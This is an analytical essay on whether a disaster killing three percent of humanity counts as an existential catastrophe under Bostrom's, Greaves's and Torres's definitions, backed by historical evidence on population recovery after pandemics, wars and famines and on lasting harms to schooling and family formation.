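The chapter *Endgame Philosophy* argues against Bostrom that genocide fits his own definition of an existential risk, because its perpetrators seek to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the earth. The point about permanence is fair, since later population growth cannot bring back a destroyed people. A defender of Bostrom would reply that the loss has to be drastic for humanity as a whole, and that his scheme already treats genocide as terminal for the people it strikes. This reply saves the definition, but only by measuring the destruction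 of a people solely by its effect on the future of the species.

### How likely the loss has to be

Greaves turns "a large fraction" into a condition that one can calculate. She takes the expected value of humanity's future before the event and subtracts from it the expected value once the event is assumed to happen. The event is an existential catastrophe if

expected value lost through the event > α × expected value that immediate extinction would destroy

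Here α is a fraction below 1, and extinction is painless and immediate, so the right-hand side measures only the value of the future. Greaves suggests 90 percent for α and says that 50 percent would also be reasonable. She accepts that the number is somewhat arbitrary, since the concept is vague in the same way.

Suppose that a three percent toll has probability *p* of causing the total loss of humanity's future and otherwise does no long-term harm. Let *W* be the expected value of the future before the event. Assuming that the event happens, the expected value is (1 − *p*) × *W*, so the event costs *p* × *W*. Immediate extinction would cost *W*. The condition becomes

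*p* × *W* > α × *W*, or *p* > α

Whatever the death toll *d*, the disaster is therefore an existential catastrophe only if it makes total loss more than 90 percent likely, or more than 50 percent likely with the lower value of α.

A lasting population gap hardly changes the probability required. If the future is three percent less valuable even when nothing worse happens, the expected loss is *p* + 0.03 × (1 − *p*) as a fraction of *W*. The disaster then qualifies when *p* exceeds 48.5 percent instead of 50, or 89.7 percent instead of 90. Partial losses also count, so a disaster with a 40 percent chance of destroying all of *W* and a further 30 percent chance of destroying half of it has an expected loss of 55 percent, which is enough at the lower α.

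The condition also takes into account dangers that already existed. Suppose humanity had an 80 percent chance of keeping its future before the disaster and has a 60 percent chance after it. The expected value has fallen by a quarter, so the event does not qualify, even though the chance of losing that future has doubled from 20 to 40 percent.

Estimates for nuclear war show how demanding this is. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5 percent, and the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1 percent. These figures imply that such a war would have roughly a 2 percent chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential. On these estimates, a war that might kill billions of people would fall far short of α, and would be an existential catastrophe only if it did destroy that potential.

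An event that kills very few people can have a high *p*. Greaves mentions President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". If such a war were certain to destroy the whole future, the crisis would have had a *p* of 33 to 50 percent, only just too low for the lower α. If the war had only a 2 percent chance of doing so, as Ord's estimates imply, *p* would be about 1 percent. The classification depends almost entirely on what the war would do to later generations, and very little on how many people the crisis itself killed.

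The probability *p* includes only the danger that the event causes. Suppose that a virus made in a laboratory kills three percent of humanity, and everyone learns from the outbreak how easy such viruses are to make. People would have good reason to become more pessimistic, but the ease of making the virus was already a danger before the outbreak. Ordinary updating, which treats the outbreak as evidence, would include that danger in *p* as well. Greaves therefore prefers a method called counterfactual imaging, which considers how things would go if the event happened while keeping fixed whatever the event did not cause. The probabilities are also those supported by the evidence available before the disaster.

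### Before and after the fact

The answer for the same event can differ under Greaves's after-the-fact version. For example, two disasters could each kill three percent of humanity, but one could have a 10 percent chance of causing total loss and the other a 60 percent chance, with α set at 50 percent.

| Chance of total loss (*p*) | What then happens | Existential catastrophe before the fact? | Existential catastrophe after the fact? |
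|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Humanity recovers fully | No | No |
| 10% | The future is lost | No | Yes |
| 60% | Humanity recovers fully | Yes | No |
| 60% | The future is lost | Yes | Yes |

Under the expected-value version, whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on what people knew when it struck. The population's full recovery after the 60 percent disaster shows that humanity was lucky, but the disaster still counts as an existential catastrophe. This is odd in ordinary speech, though Greaves has an answer to a similar oddity. If a seemingly permanent dictatorship falls against the odds, one can say that an existential catastrophe was followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an equally large and unexpected gain.

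The after-the-fact version fits the common idea that a catastrophe has to turn out badly, but nobody can apply it with certainty at the time. Even a full recovery in 2030 would leave the answer open, because the deaths might have started a chain of events that destroys the future in 2080. This version can also have strange results. Greaves imagines that helping someone across the road changes who is later born and so leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Under this version, helping that person would be an existential catastrophe.

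One might avoid this by counting only the losses within the event itself, as people do when they call a tsunami a catastrophe because of the people it drowned. Greaves rejects this because in every standard example, including extinction, most of the loss is spread over the time that follows. The same objection applies to judging the death of three percent of humanity only by the dead and their replacements.

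Ord's term "potential" could lead to a third answer. If it means the best future that is still possible, a disaster with a 99 percent chance of causing total loss has not yet destroyed any potential, because a good future is still possible. Greaves argues against this reading with the example of a world dictatorship that has a 1 percent chance of falling. The best future is still possible after the dictatorship takes over, yet she thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe. Ord would probably agree, since he includes collapses with a remote chance of recovery. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value, which seems right for cases like these.

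### Existential risk factors

A disaster can be far below α and still make the loss of humanity's future more likely. An existential risk factor raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. Under Greaves's expected-value version, a disaster that kills three percent of humanity is an existential risk factor whether its *p* is 10 percent or one in a million.

We therefore learn little from the label until someone estimates *p*, but even a small *p* can matter enormously. Bostrom's most conservative estimate of the future is 10^16 human lives, which assumes that a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years. If *p* is one in a million, the expected loss is 10 billion lives, forty times the disaster's death toll. Someone who gives little weight to people who may never exist will not accept that comparison. On the total view, however, the main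 harm of an event that is not an existential catastrophe can still be the risk it creates for the future.

### Torres's objections to Bostrom's wording

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, argues that Bostrom's definition is less clear than it looks. One objection is that "potential" means different things to different people. A transhumanist, who wants people to use technology to move beyond their present nature, may see humanity's potential in greater productivity and intelligence. An anarcho-primitivist may think people fulfil it by returning to hunting and gathering. Torres sees no facts that could settle the dispute.

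Bostrom accepts in his 2013 paper that the concept is partly evaluative. He adds that people have reason to avoid an outcome they are sure would not be good, even if they are unsure whether it would be bad. Disagreement about what is good would still matter a great deal for a collapse like Hanson's, in which a hundred survivors become hunter-gatherers, since an anarcho-primitivist might welcome how they live. It matters much less for the death of three percent of people if technology, institutions and ways of life stay as they were, because humanity's potential would be about the same on either view.

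Torres also thinks "permanent" is too strong, because it excludes a civilisation that stays crippled for millions or even billions of years and then recovers. One reply is to measure the value lost. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and humanity spends 600 million of them in misery, it has lost more than half of its future by any ordinary reckoning, even if it then recovers. The expected-value version can count this loss, but only without Greaves's added condition of permanence, because the future that remains after the recovery is unharmed. Her condition excludes the short-lived sadist, but it makes the definition open to Torres's objection again.

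The objection doesn't support calling a three percent death toll existential, because the population would return to its earlier level in four years, which is quick on any reading. Even Hanson's twenty thousand years are only 0.002 percent of a billion years. The objection does show that "humanity recovers eventually" is a poor test, since "eventually" could mean after almost all the available time has passed.

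Two further objections concern extinction. In a "good extinction", humans gradually evolve into a wiser and kinder species, so *Homo sapiens* disappears, but nothing bad need have happened. Torres notes that this is a problem only for people who equate existential risk with the end of our species, and that Bostrom's broader phrase avoids it. For "bad extinction", Torres imagines computer copies of a religious extremist's mind that become superintelligent, kill all humans and build a prosperous civilisation in space. Intelligent life from Earth survives and flourishes, so under Bostrom's 2002 wording this is not an existential catastrophe.

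The 2013 wording partly answers this, because it refers to the potential for desirable development, and a civilisation of murderous fanatics may not be desirable however rich it is. But if their lives were as good as any that humans could have had, Greaves's impartial approach implies that replacing us need not be an existential catastrophe. Many people will find that hard to accept. The killing would be no less terrible, but the term would not cover something that most people would expect it to cover.

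Torres's last complaint is about the 2008 diagram, which puts personal, local, global and transgenerational risks on one scale. The first three describe how widely an event spreads, and the last describes how long its effects continue. The bombing of Hiroshima, for example, was local, but several generations have lived with its effects. Torres proposes to separate the two and call a catastrophe existential if it is global in space, transgenerational in time and terminal in intensity, for either the present population or any future one that we care about. The answer then depends on who "we" are, which is hardly clearer than "potential". Separating space from time is still an improvement, and it makes a three percent toll easier to classify. If the deaths occurred all over the world and left a lasting gap, the event would be global and transgenerational. It would not be terminal, though, because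 97 percent of people would survive and their descendants could still live well.

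## What happened to population after past disasters

At present birth and death rates, the world would replace a three percent loss in about four years. Several past disasters killed between one and three percent of humanity, so they offer a rough test of that calculation. World population later rose above its earlier level after each one. It is harder to establish how long this took, whether population returned to its earlier trend, and whether the disaster affected the growth that followed.

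### World totals since 1800

The League of Nations began publishing yearly population figures for every territory in 1925. For earlier periods, most historians relied on world totals for single dates, often decades apart, so a disaster between two dates might not show up in them. *How many people on earth?* (Federico and Tena-Junguito, 2023) estimates the population of 174 countries, colonies and other territories for each year from 1800 to 1938.

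For each polity, they started from the most reliable censuses, population registers and estimates by other historians. They drew straight lines between the years with data and adjusted them where they knew of a famine or an epidemic. Where no source went back to 1800, they extended the series backwards using growth rates from later periods or from similar places nearby. For 31 African polities, they worked back from the 1950 population. They then added up all the polities to get the world total. A straight line between two censuses cannot show a sudden loss and recovery, so the series includes disasters only where other evidence of them survives.

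Federico and Tena-Junguito's *Why did world population double from 1800 to 1938?* uses these figures to compare growth during the two largest crises with growth before and after them.

| Period | World growth per year | Main disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 0.50% | – |
| 1850–1870 | 0.08% | Taiping civil war in China |
| 1871–1913 | 0.84% | – |
| 1913–1920 | 0.04% | First World War, influenza, Russian civil war and famine |
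| 1920–1938 | 1.16% | – |

World population fell in only eight of these years: 1826, 1862 to 1866, and 1918 to 1919. The fall in 1826 may not be real, since it comes from a sudden drop in the Chinese figures that matches no known disaster.

World population fell by only 6.3 million, or 0.34 percent, from 1917 to 1918, though it was about 23 million lower than it would have been with normal growth. After 1920 it grew by about 21 million a year, so it probably passed its 1917 level in about 1920.

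The return to path took much longer. The following estimate is arithmetic from the growth rates in the table, not a finding of the two historians. Between 1913 and 1920 the world grew 0.80 percentage points a year more slowly than before the war, which over seven years adds up to a shortfall of about 5.6 percent. After 1920 it grew 0.32 points faster than before the war. Closing the gap at that pace takes

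5.6 / 0.32 = 17.5 years

The population would then have returned to its pre-war path in 1937 or 1938, just before the next world war.

India's population loss between 1917 and 1919 is the closest match to the disaster in the recovery argument. The population fell by 2.8 percent, mostly because of influenza, and then grew by 1.11 percent a year. At that rate it would have returned to its 1917 level in about 1922 and to its earlier growth path about four years later. These dates are rough because the yearly figures between censuses are partly reconstructed.

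### Whether the growth was a recovery

These calculations assume that without the disaster, growth would have continued at the old rate, which is doubtful. Our World in Data's *Do famines curb population growth?* (2018) attributes the rapid growth of the twentieth century to death rates falling before birth rates did. Death rates would probably have fallen first even without the war and the influenza, and growth would then have sped up too.

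The timing and location of the faster growth also suggest that it was not mainly a rebound. Federico and Tena-Junguito point out that world growth rose gradually from 1921 until the eve of the Second World War, whereas a rebound would more likely have started with a jump and then faded. Growth rose from 0.27 percent a year before 1920 to 1.36 percent afterwards in sub-Saharan Africa, and from almost nothing to 1.47 percent after 1925 in China. In Central Europe, which had fought in the First World War, growth fell from 0.84 percent to 0.56 percent after 1923.

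The two historians therefore use a different assumption to estimate how much the crisis reduced world population. They suppose that the population would have grown from 1914 to 1919 as fast as it had since 1890, and after that at its actual rate. On this assumption, the world would have had 2.8 percent more people in 1938, and the gap would never close. They also start from a smaller gap, partly because they count five lost years instead of seven. If the population did catch up by 0.32 points a year, it would have closed their gap in less than nine years.

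So the same records are compatible with population returning to its expected path after nine years, after eighteen years or never. The gradual rise in growth seems to favour the view that it never returned, but nobody could observe how population would have grown without the war.

The Taiping war was a much larger shock. China's population fell from 438.9 million in 1852 to 357.8 million in 1871, a loss equal to 18 percent of China's population and 6 or 7 percent of the world's. Including the growth China would normally have had, the shortfall by the end was up to 110 million people. World population hardly grew for twenty years. By the same calculation, it would have returned to its earlier path in the mid-1890s, but again only because growth had sped up everywhere.

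China's population took decades longer to recover than the world's, because births in other countries made up the global loss sooner. Federico and Tena-Junguito's figures for 1917 imply a Chinese population of about 440 million, so China took roughly 65 years to return to its 1852 level. That is close to the recovery-time formula's prediction that, at China's pre-war growth rate of 0.4 percent a year, replacing the loss would take 51 years from 1871, or until 1922.

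### How reliable the totals are

The uncertainty in these totals is larger than any of the shocks. Federico and Tena-Junguito grade every figure from A to E. The error band is 2.5 percent wide for grade A, which includes the Scandinavian countries, and more than 40 percent wide for grade E, which is conjecture. For the world as a whole, the band narrows over the period from 18.7 to 12.4 percent of the population, while the shortfalls in the two crises were about 8 and 6 percent.

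The crises could still have been real. If officials miss the same tenth of the population in every census, the totals are wrong but the growth rates are right. But a disaster can also disrupt the counting. China's population registration system, for example, collapsed when the Taiping war broke out, so some of the 81 million people who disappeared from the figures may have been alive and uncounted.

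The 2025 version of the *Federico-Tena World Population Historical Database* has new margins of error and no longer includes the section on population shocks. An update in January 2026 changed most of the African series and, slightly, the world total. The crisis estimates come from the earlier versions and are best read as orders of magnitude.

### Single countries

World totals also don't show that many populations did not recover quickly. Federico and Tena-Junguito define a crisis as any absolute fall in a polity's population and find 365 of them, in 121 of the 174 polities. Of these, 210 lasted no more than three years, but 101 lasted more than ten. Those long crises lasted 27 years on average and account for over four fifths of all crisis years. The median long crisis lasted 51 years in Oceania and 41 in Africa, where the slave trade, drought, conquest and cattle plague followed one another.

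Premise 2 of the recovery argument, that the population keeps growing after the event, was therefore false for many populations for a generation or more. It held for the world because the populations in long decline were a small share of humanity, and even the near-destruction of a small population can barely change the world total. Australia's Aboriginal population fell by 87 percent between 1815 and 1933. Federico and Tena-Junguito calculate that if all the native peoples of Oceania had grown by 0.5 percent a year instead of declining, the world would have had 0.1 percent more people in 1938.

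### Death tolls as shares of humanity

Estimates of the death toll from the 1918 influenza pandemic differ by a factor of almost six. Fabiano, in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, prefers an estimate of 17.5 million deaths, or 0.9 percent of humanity. The highest figure in the literature is 100 million, or 5.3 percent. The researchers who proposed it had country estimates that added up to far less. They raised the total to 50 million to account for missing countries, and then to a possible 100 million without explaining that number.

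Federico and Tena-Junguito estimate that the world had about 39 million fewer people in 1918 and 1919 than normal growth would have produced. Subtracting war losses leaves about 35 million, and they think it highly unlikely that the flu's toll reached 40 million. Fabiano reports that any toll above 25 million requires implausible assumptions, such as that censuses around the world missed the drop. The two results may be closer than they look, because the 35 million includes births that never happened. A toll of 1 to 2 percent of the world's population seems most likely, well below Wikipedia's range of 3 to 6 percent.

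| Disaster | Share of humanity killed | World total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 1.1% | Almost no growth from 1913 to 1920 |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 0.9–5.3%, probably 1–2% | Fell by 0.34% in 1918, then rose |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 3.1% | About 10% higher in 1950 than in 1940 |
| COVID-19, to April 2022 | 0.08–0.26% | Passed 8 billion in November 2022 |

Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the essay *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, gives single estimates of 20 million and 70 million deaths for the two wars, and the true range around each is surely wide. Fabiano's lower figure for COVID-19 counts reported deaths, and the higher one is an estimate of all deaths above the normal number. Even the higher figure, about 21 million, equals less than four months of world population growth.

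The Second World War is the only one of these disasters that probably killed three percent of humanity, but it falls in a gap between two yearly population series. Federico and Tena-Junguito's ends in 1938, and the UN's begins in 1950. *How many people on earth?* compares older estimates for single years. Most of them put world population at about 2.3 billion in 1940 and 2.5 billion in 1950, a rise of about a tenth in a decade that included most of the war. These estimates are too sparse to show whether the total fell in any single year, or when it returned to its 1939 level if it did. But it must have returned within about a decade, and probably much sooner.

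World population grew about 0.95 percent a year in the 1940s, against 1.16 percent before the war, so by 1950 it was roughly 2 percent smaller than it would have been at the pre-war rate. Growth then climbed to 2 percent a year in the late 1960s, so the population almost certainly rose above its pre-war path within a couple of decades. Falling death rates explain much of this, as they do after 1920, and they would have fallen without the war too.

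### How often such disasters happen

Steinhardt, a computer scientist, compiled his list from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. Eleven events since 1500 killed at least 1 percent of humanity in less than a decade.

| Event | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 70 million | 3.1% |
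| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 41 million | 2.2% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico, 1545–1548 | 9 million | 1.7% |
| Deccan famine, India, 1630–1632 | 7 million | 1.4% |
| Smallpox, Mexico, 1519–1520 | 6 million | 1.3% |
| Famines in east-central China, 1907–1911 | 22 million | 1.3% |
| Bengal famine, 1769–1773 | 10 million | 1.2% |
| Chalisa famine, India, 1783–1784 | 11 million | 1.2% |
| Doji bara famine, India, 1789–1793 | 11 million | 1.2% |
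| Famine in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere, 1876–1879 | 17 million | 1.2% |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 20 million | 1.1% |

Most of these events killed just over 1 percent of humanity, so we know much more from them about tolls of one percent than of three or five. The Taiping war is missing because it lasted longer than a decade, although Federico and Tena-Junguito consider it the largest demographic shock between 1800 and 1938.

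Steinhardt's rate of 0.2 percent a year for disasters that kill 10 percent of humanity is less well supported than his rate for smaller disasters. No event since 1500 on his list comes near that toll. He gets the rate from a pattern in his data that events ten times as deadly are a tenth as frequent. The same pattern would imply three or four events since 1500 that killed at least 3 percent, and his list has one, though with so few events the difference could be chance.

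The death tolls for the deadliest events on the full list, which goes back to 230 BC, also look too high. Steinhardt estimates that the Black Death killed 27.2 percent of the world's population and that the Plague of Justinian, in the sixth century, killed 14.9 percent. Fabiano estimates about 10 percent for the Black Death and 0.6 to 4.4 percent for the Plague of Justinian, and he finds that Wikipedia's death tolls tend to be too high. If he is right, humanity has suffered at most one sudden loss of 10 percent in more than two thousand years.

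There are errors in the other direction too. Steinhardt thinks older disasters are very likely underreported, since the number on record jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. He also says the period since the 1950s has been unusually calm, which he attributes to better food production and storage and to American dominance. He expects the effect on famine to last but is less confident about the effect on war.

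### Europe after the Black Death

The plague of 1346 to 1353 killed between a quarter and two thirds of all Europeans. Historians usually say the population returned to its earlier level in the sixteenth century, 150 to 200 years later.

Europe took a long time to recover from the plague, partly because pre-industrial populations grew very slowly. Federico and Tena-Junguito put growth in Western Europe at 0.19 percent a year between 1560 and 1613. At that rate, a population that lost a third of its people would take about 210 years to recover, and one that lost two thirds would take almost 580. The plague also returned in the 1360s, and outbreaks continued for more than three centuries, so Europe had to recover from a series of disasters.

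The share of humanity that the plague killed is much less certain than the share of Europeans. Fabiano reports figures from 5 to 44 percent and builds up his own estimate by region:

- If one European in three died, that was 5.5 percent of the world's population.
- If the Middle East and North Africa lost the same proportion, as one expert estimates for Syria and Egypt, that adds 1.5 percent.
- If China had half Europe's death rate, that adds another 3 percent.

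The plague killed an estimated 10 percent of the world's people. This estimate depends mostly on Asia, which had over half the world's population and for which there are almost no records of the plague. The total would be 7 percent if no one in Asia died, and 13 percent if China's death rate matched Europe's. Doubling the European toll to two thirds would add 5.5 percentage points to any of these totals. A world toll of 44 percent, which Fabiano calls nearly impossible, would require a higher death rate worldwide than he assumes for Europe.

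Past world population is uncertain. Guinnane (2023) writes that we have "only a rough idea" of the population of most parts of the world before 1500. He warns against relying on the *Atlas of World Population History* by McEvedy and Jones (1978), from which many later databases took their figures.

The world's population would recover from Fabiano's death toll of 10 percent in about 12 years at today's growth rate, but would need more than half a century at the growth rate of sixteenth-century Europe.

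### Ireland after the famine

Ireland's population fell from 8.3 million in 1845 to 6.3 million in 1852, after a disease destroyed the potato crop that much of the country lived on. About a million people died and another million emigrated. By 1911 the island had about half as many people as in 1841. Its population began to grow again only in the late twentieth century and is still smaller than it was before the famine.

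Ireland's population kept falling mainly because people emigrated. According to Our World in Data, 4.18 million people left Ireland between 1851 and 1900, almost as many as the 4.56 million who died there. The historian Cormac Ó Gráda estimates that a young person in the decades after the famine was more likely to leave than stay. Birth rates were also lower than in England and Scotland, because more people married late or not at all.

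How much of this the famine caused is debatable. It certainly started the mass departure, but emigration had been high for decades beforehand and continued long after living standards improved. Married couples went on having many children, and the areas hit hardest by the famine had the largest excess of births over deaths. Our World in Data concludes that later economic and social changes explain most of the depopulation. That seems reasonable for the later decades but less convincing for the first one or two, because people who had already moved to America made it easier for their relatives to follow.

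China's famine of 1959 to 1961 had a very different outcome from Ireland's. It killed 2 to 5 percent of the population and prevented a similar number of births. That death toll fits the recovery argument much more closely than Ireland's loss does. Births surged immediately afterward and made up for much of the loss. Our World in Data finds almost no discernible long-run effect on China's population.

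These two cases support the recovery argument for the world total. Emigration lowered Ireland's population but not the world's, because the emigrants and their descendants count in the totals for America and Britain. Ireland does show, however, that a population doesn't recover automatically. Recovery depends on how many children the survivors have and where they choose to live, and a disaster can change both.

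### The Americas after 1492

After 1492, Europeans brought smallpox, measles and other diseases to the Americas, where people had no immunity to them. Epidemics, war, forced labour and displacement killed most of the native population over several generations. Nobody knows how many people died, and Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) argues that estimates of the original population vary by a factor of 20.

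This makes it impossible to say when the Americas returned to their earlier population. Federico and Tena-Junguito put the hemisphere's share of the world's population at 2.5 percent in 1800, 6.5 percent in 1870 and 10.4 percent in 1913. That works out to about 25 million, 80 million and 190 million people.

| If the population in 1492 was | The Americas regained it |
|---|---|
| 10 million | before 1800 |
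| 50 million | between 1800 and 1870 |
| 100 million | between 1870 and 1913 |

The recovery therefore took somewhere between less than three centuries and about four, and this table covers only half of the disputed range.

The total population of the Americas had recovered by 1913, but most of the growth came from European settlers, enslaved Africans and their descendants. The native population of North America continued to fall, by 62 percent between 1800 and 1890. The total doesn't show that many of the peoples who lived in the Americas in 1492 no longer existed by 1913.

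The share of humanity killed is equally uncertain. Steinhardt lists two Mexican epidemics, with tolls of 1.3 and 1.7 percent. In *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, Grilo (2024) estimates that epidemics, mostly in the Americas, killed 10.3 percent of humanity in 1520 and over 7 percent in each year from 1545 to 1548. His figures are higher largely because he assumes that records captured only 4 percent of epidemic deaths in 1400 and 10 percent in 1700, so he multiplies the recorded deaths for 1520 by almost 16.

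That assumption cannot be right for Mexico in the 1540s. It implies about 150 million deaths in four years, far more people than could plausibly have been living in the Americas by then. Steinhardt's figure for the same epidemic is 9 million. Large corrections for underreporting may make sense for small, unrecorded outbreaks, but much less so for the most famous epidemics of the century.

We may also learn little about future pandemics from the American case. In a comment on Grilo's post, Jeff Kaufman points out that today's population is not cut off from a larger one that carries many diseases adapted to humans, so the conditions of 1492 could not easily recur naturally. Kaufman worries more about pandemics that people create, for which there is no historical record.

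### What these records cannot show

To estimate whether a population returned to the path it would have followed without a disaster, researchers have to guess what that path was, and the guess is often hard to defend. Europe had already been through a great famine in 1315 to 1317, so its population may have stopped growing before the plague arrived. Ireland might have lost millions of emigrants to America even without the famine. If so, part of the population shortfall that people attribute to each disaster would have occurred anyway.

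There is also no past example of a worldwide loss at today's low fertility. After 1920 and after 1945, the world was entering the fastest population growth in its history. China's surge of births in the 1960s came from couples who expected to have large families. The closest parallel to today may be Central Europe between the wars, where birth rates were already falling. The population there grew more slowly after the First World War than before it. This is weak evidence, because it covers one region over fifteen years and the war had also ruined the region's economy, but it does not support the idea that a modern population would grow faster to replace its dead.

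Another problem is that only survivors can keep records. Suppose each of Steinhardt's eleven disasters had a one in four chance of causing human extinction. Humanity would have had about a 4 percent chance of surviving all eleven, so its survival looks like good evidence that the risk was lower. If the chance of extinction had been one in ten each time, humanity would have had a 31 percent chance of surviving them all. Eleven survivals are therefore weak evidence about risks of that size, even if we ignore the fact that only survivors can keep records.

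Humanity's survival of past disasters is clearly weaker evidence of safety than it would be if we could also have observed an extinction. Had any of these disasters ended humanity, nobody would be here to record it, so anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in four. How much this should weaken the evidence is disputed, because a low risk also makes it more likely that someone would be here to look back.

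This bias hardly affects the evidence on how fast populations recover, because a disaster that kills three percent of people leaves plenty of survivors to record what follows, whether recovery takes four years or forty. It does affect the evidence on whether a disaster of that size could set off something much worse, because no one would be left to record a case that ended in human extinction.

Genetic studies suggest that the human population outside Africa shrank by 40 to 90 percent at some point tens of thousands of years ago, perhaps after the eruption of the Toba supervolcano. This is the largest population fall for which there is any evidence. Fabiano warns that the date and cause are uncertain and that the fall was spread over hundreds of generations. The studies also measure the number of people who passed on their genes, which is usually smaller than the number alive. Humanity recovered,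 but geneticists can study the fall only through the descendants of survivors, so they could not have found that everyone died.

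## Lasting damage that a headcount misses

World population was probably back above its 1917 level by about 1920, when many of the children born during the influenza pandemic were still toddlers. A population total could not show whether the pandemic had harmed those children. Economists have looked for this kind of harm by comparing people or places that a disaster hit hard with others that it hit less hard, and following both for decades. If the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, a later gap between them measures damage that lasted after the population recovered. Most of the objections to these studies are about whether the groups would in fact have developed alike.

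The studies test the recovery argument's unstated premise that the drop in population is the only loss that could have been permanent.

### Health and schooling after the 1918 influenza

In the most famous study of this kind, *Is the 1918 Influenza Pandemic Over?* (2006), the economist Douglas Almond tested whether poor conditions before birth do lasting harm. The influenza struck the United States without warning in the autumn of 1918 and had largely gone by January, so babies born a few months apart were exposed to very different conditions in the womb. In the censuses of 1960, 1970 and 1980, he found that Americans born in 1919 had less schooling, lower incomes and more physical disability than those born in surrounding years.

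Beach, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the Long-Term Impact of In Utero Exposure to the 1918 Influenza*, reproduced his main estimates almost exactly. Among 114,000 men in the 1960 census, all born between 1912 and 1922, those born in 1919 were 2.1 percentage points less likely to have finished high school than the trend predicted, and they had 0.15 years less schooling. Only about a third of women of childbearing age caught the influenza. If infection alone caused the gap, the effect on the sons of infected mothers was about three times as large:

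2.1 / 0.33 ≈ 6.4 percentage points

In an earlier draft, Almond (2005) estimated that men whose mothers had been ill were 20 percent more likely to have a disability that kept them from working, and had wages 5 to 6 percent lower. Women whose mothers had been ill had about 2 percent fewer children, so the harm may even have made the next generation smaller. He thought such estimates were probably too low because stillbirths rose by 60 percent in October 1918, and if the weakest babies died, the survivors in the census were stronger than average.

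Beach and colleagues object that the parents of children born in 1919 were not typical. American troop numbers overseas peaked at the end of 1918, as the influenza did. The draft passed over men in poor health and men whose families depended on their wages, so the men who stayed home and fathered children were poorer on average. In the 1920 census, fathers of children born in 1919 were more likely to be illiterate and had lower-status jobs than fathers of slightly older children. Their sons might have left school earlier even without the pandemic.

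Beach and colleagues then adjusted for family background in several ways. Some of their data came from men who enlisted in the Second World War, whom they traced to their childhood homes in the 1930 census.

| Men compared | Adjustment | High-school gap before | Gap after | Still statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 census | Race, birthplace and parents' countries of birth | 2.1 points | 1.5 points | Yes |
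| 1960 census | Average family background by state, race and birth year | 2.2 points | 1.3 points | No |
| Enlisted men | Their own parents' characteristics | 1.7 points | 0.9 points | Yes |
| Enlisted men | Comparison with their own brothers | 1.3 points | 0.5 points | No |

The comparison between brothers is the most convincing of these, because brothers share nearly everything about their family that a census doesn't record. The timing also fits Almond's argument poorly. His draft reports that high-school graduation fell most for men born in the first quarter of 1919. Beach and colleagues find the largest shortfall in years of schooling among men born in the last quarter, who were conceived after the autumn wave had passed, although the differences between quarters could be chance.

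Almond's second method compared states where the pandemic killed many mothers with states where it killed fewer. This avoids the problem of absent fathers if the war affected all states alike. But after Beach and colleagues corrected two errors in the data, only two of 45 estimates showed significant harm, and three showed a significant benefit. Men born in the worst-hit states had less schooling than other men in the 1960 census but more in the 1970 census. Further schooling is unlikely to explain the gap of more than a year between these two estimates, because men in their forties rarely go back to school for that long.

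In their best test of Almond's finding, Beach and colleagues compared 148,550 enlisted men from 287 cities, measuring exposure by how far each city's influenza deaths exceeded the number expected for 1918. Average exposure before birth lowered high-school graduation by 1.3 percentage points after adjustment, and by 3.9 points in a comparison between brothers. When they compared only men born in 1918 and 1919, the adjusted gap was 0.9 points and no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold. This comparison may be too strict, since babies born late in 1918 were also in the womb during the pandemic. Beach and colleagues call the evidence mixed, which seems fair. There may well have been lasting harm to schooling, but it was probably smaller than Almond thought.

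*1918 Influenza Pandemic*, a study of Americans aged 70 and over, found 10 more hospital visits per 100 people among those who were in the womb during the deadly wave. It too infers exposure from dates of birth, so differences between families could explain some of the result.

### Families after the Soviet Union's missing men

The evidence for damage to family life is stronger, partly because the shock was much larger. The Second World War killed about 13.5 percent of the Soviet population, and roughly three quarters of the dead were male. Among people in their twenties, there were 91 men for every 100 women in 1941 and 65 in 1946.

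*The Lasting Effect of Sex Ratio Imbalance on Marriage and Family* (Brainerd, 2016) uses unpublished records from Soviet archives to study how the shortage of men after the war affected the women who survived. Its main data cover everyone aged 18 to 44 in the 75 regions of Russia in 1959, fourteen years after the war. Brainerd compared women of different birth years within the same region, since a woman born in 1924 faced a far worse shortage of men than one born in 1935. This removes the effect of anything that made a whole region poor or old-fashioned. She also compared women of the same birth year across regions, which removes the effect of whatever was true of that age group everywhere.

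A shortage of men about as severe as the one the war caused reduced the share of women who were married by 5 percentage points, from an average of 62 percent. More women had children outside marriage. In the cities, more women married much older men, and divorce was more common.

Brainerd's estimate for births is less secure. In her preferred model, which includes a separate trend across birth years for each region, the shortage reduced births by 54 a year per 1,000 women, more than half the average birth rate. Without those trends the reduction is about 7, and with a different adjustment for regional differences it is about 25. She also warns that births in a single year can mislead, because women may just have had their children earlier or later.

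Figures for whole lifetimes avoid this problem. Brainerd took them from the 1999 census of Belarus and the 2001 census of Ukraine, where the war had left similar shortages of men. By then the women were between 57 and 86. A severe shortage had reduced the number of children they ever had by 0.15 to 0.20, from an average of about two, and raised the share who never had children by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 10.4 percent. Some of the women may have moved between regions since the war, and the least healthy had already died, which could bias the results in either direction.

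These figures fill a gap in the standard population projections, which assume that men's deaths do not affect births. A disaster that killed 249 million men and no women this year would kill about 6 percent of the world's men, whereas the Soviet ratio of men to women fell by about a third. Scaling down Brainerd's estimate in proportion gives about 0.03 fewer children per woman. This rough guess suggests that family size would change only slightly even if three percent of humanity died and all of the dead were men.

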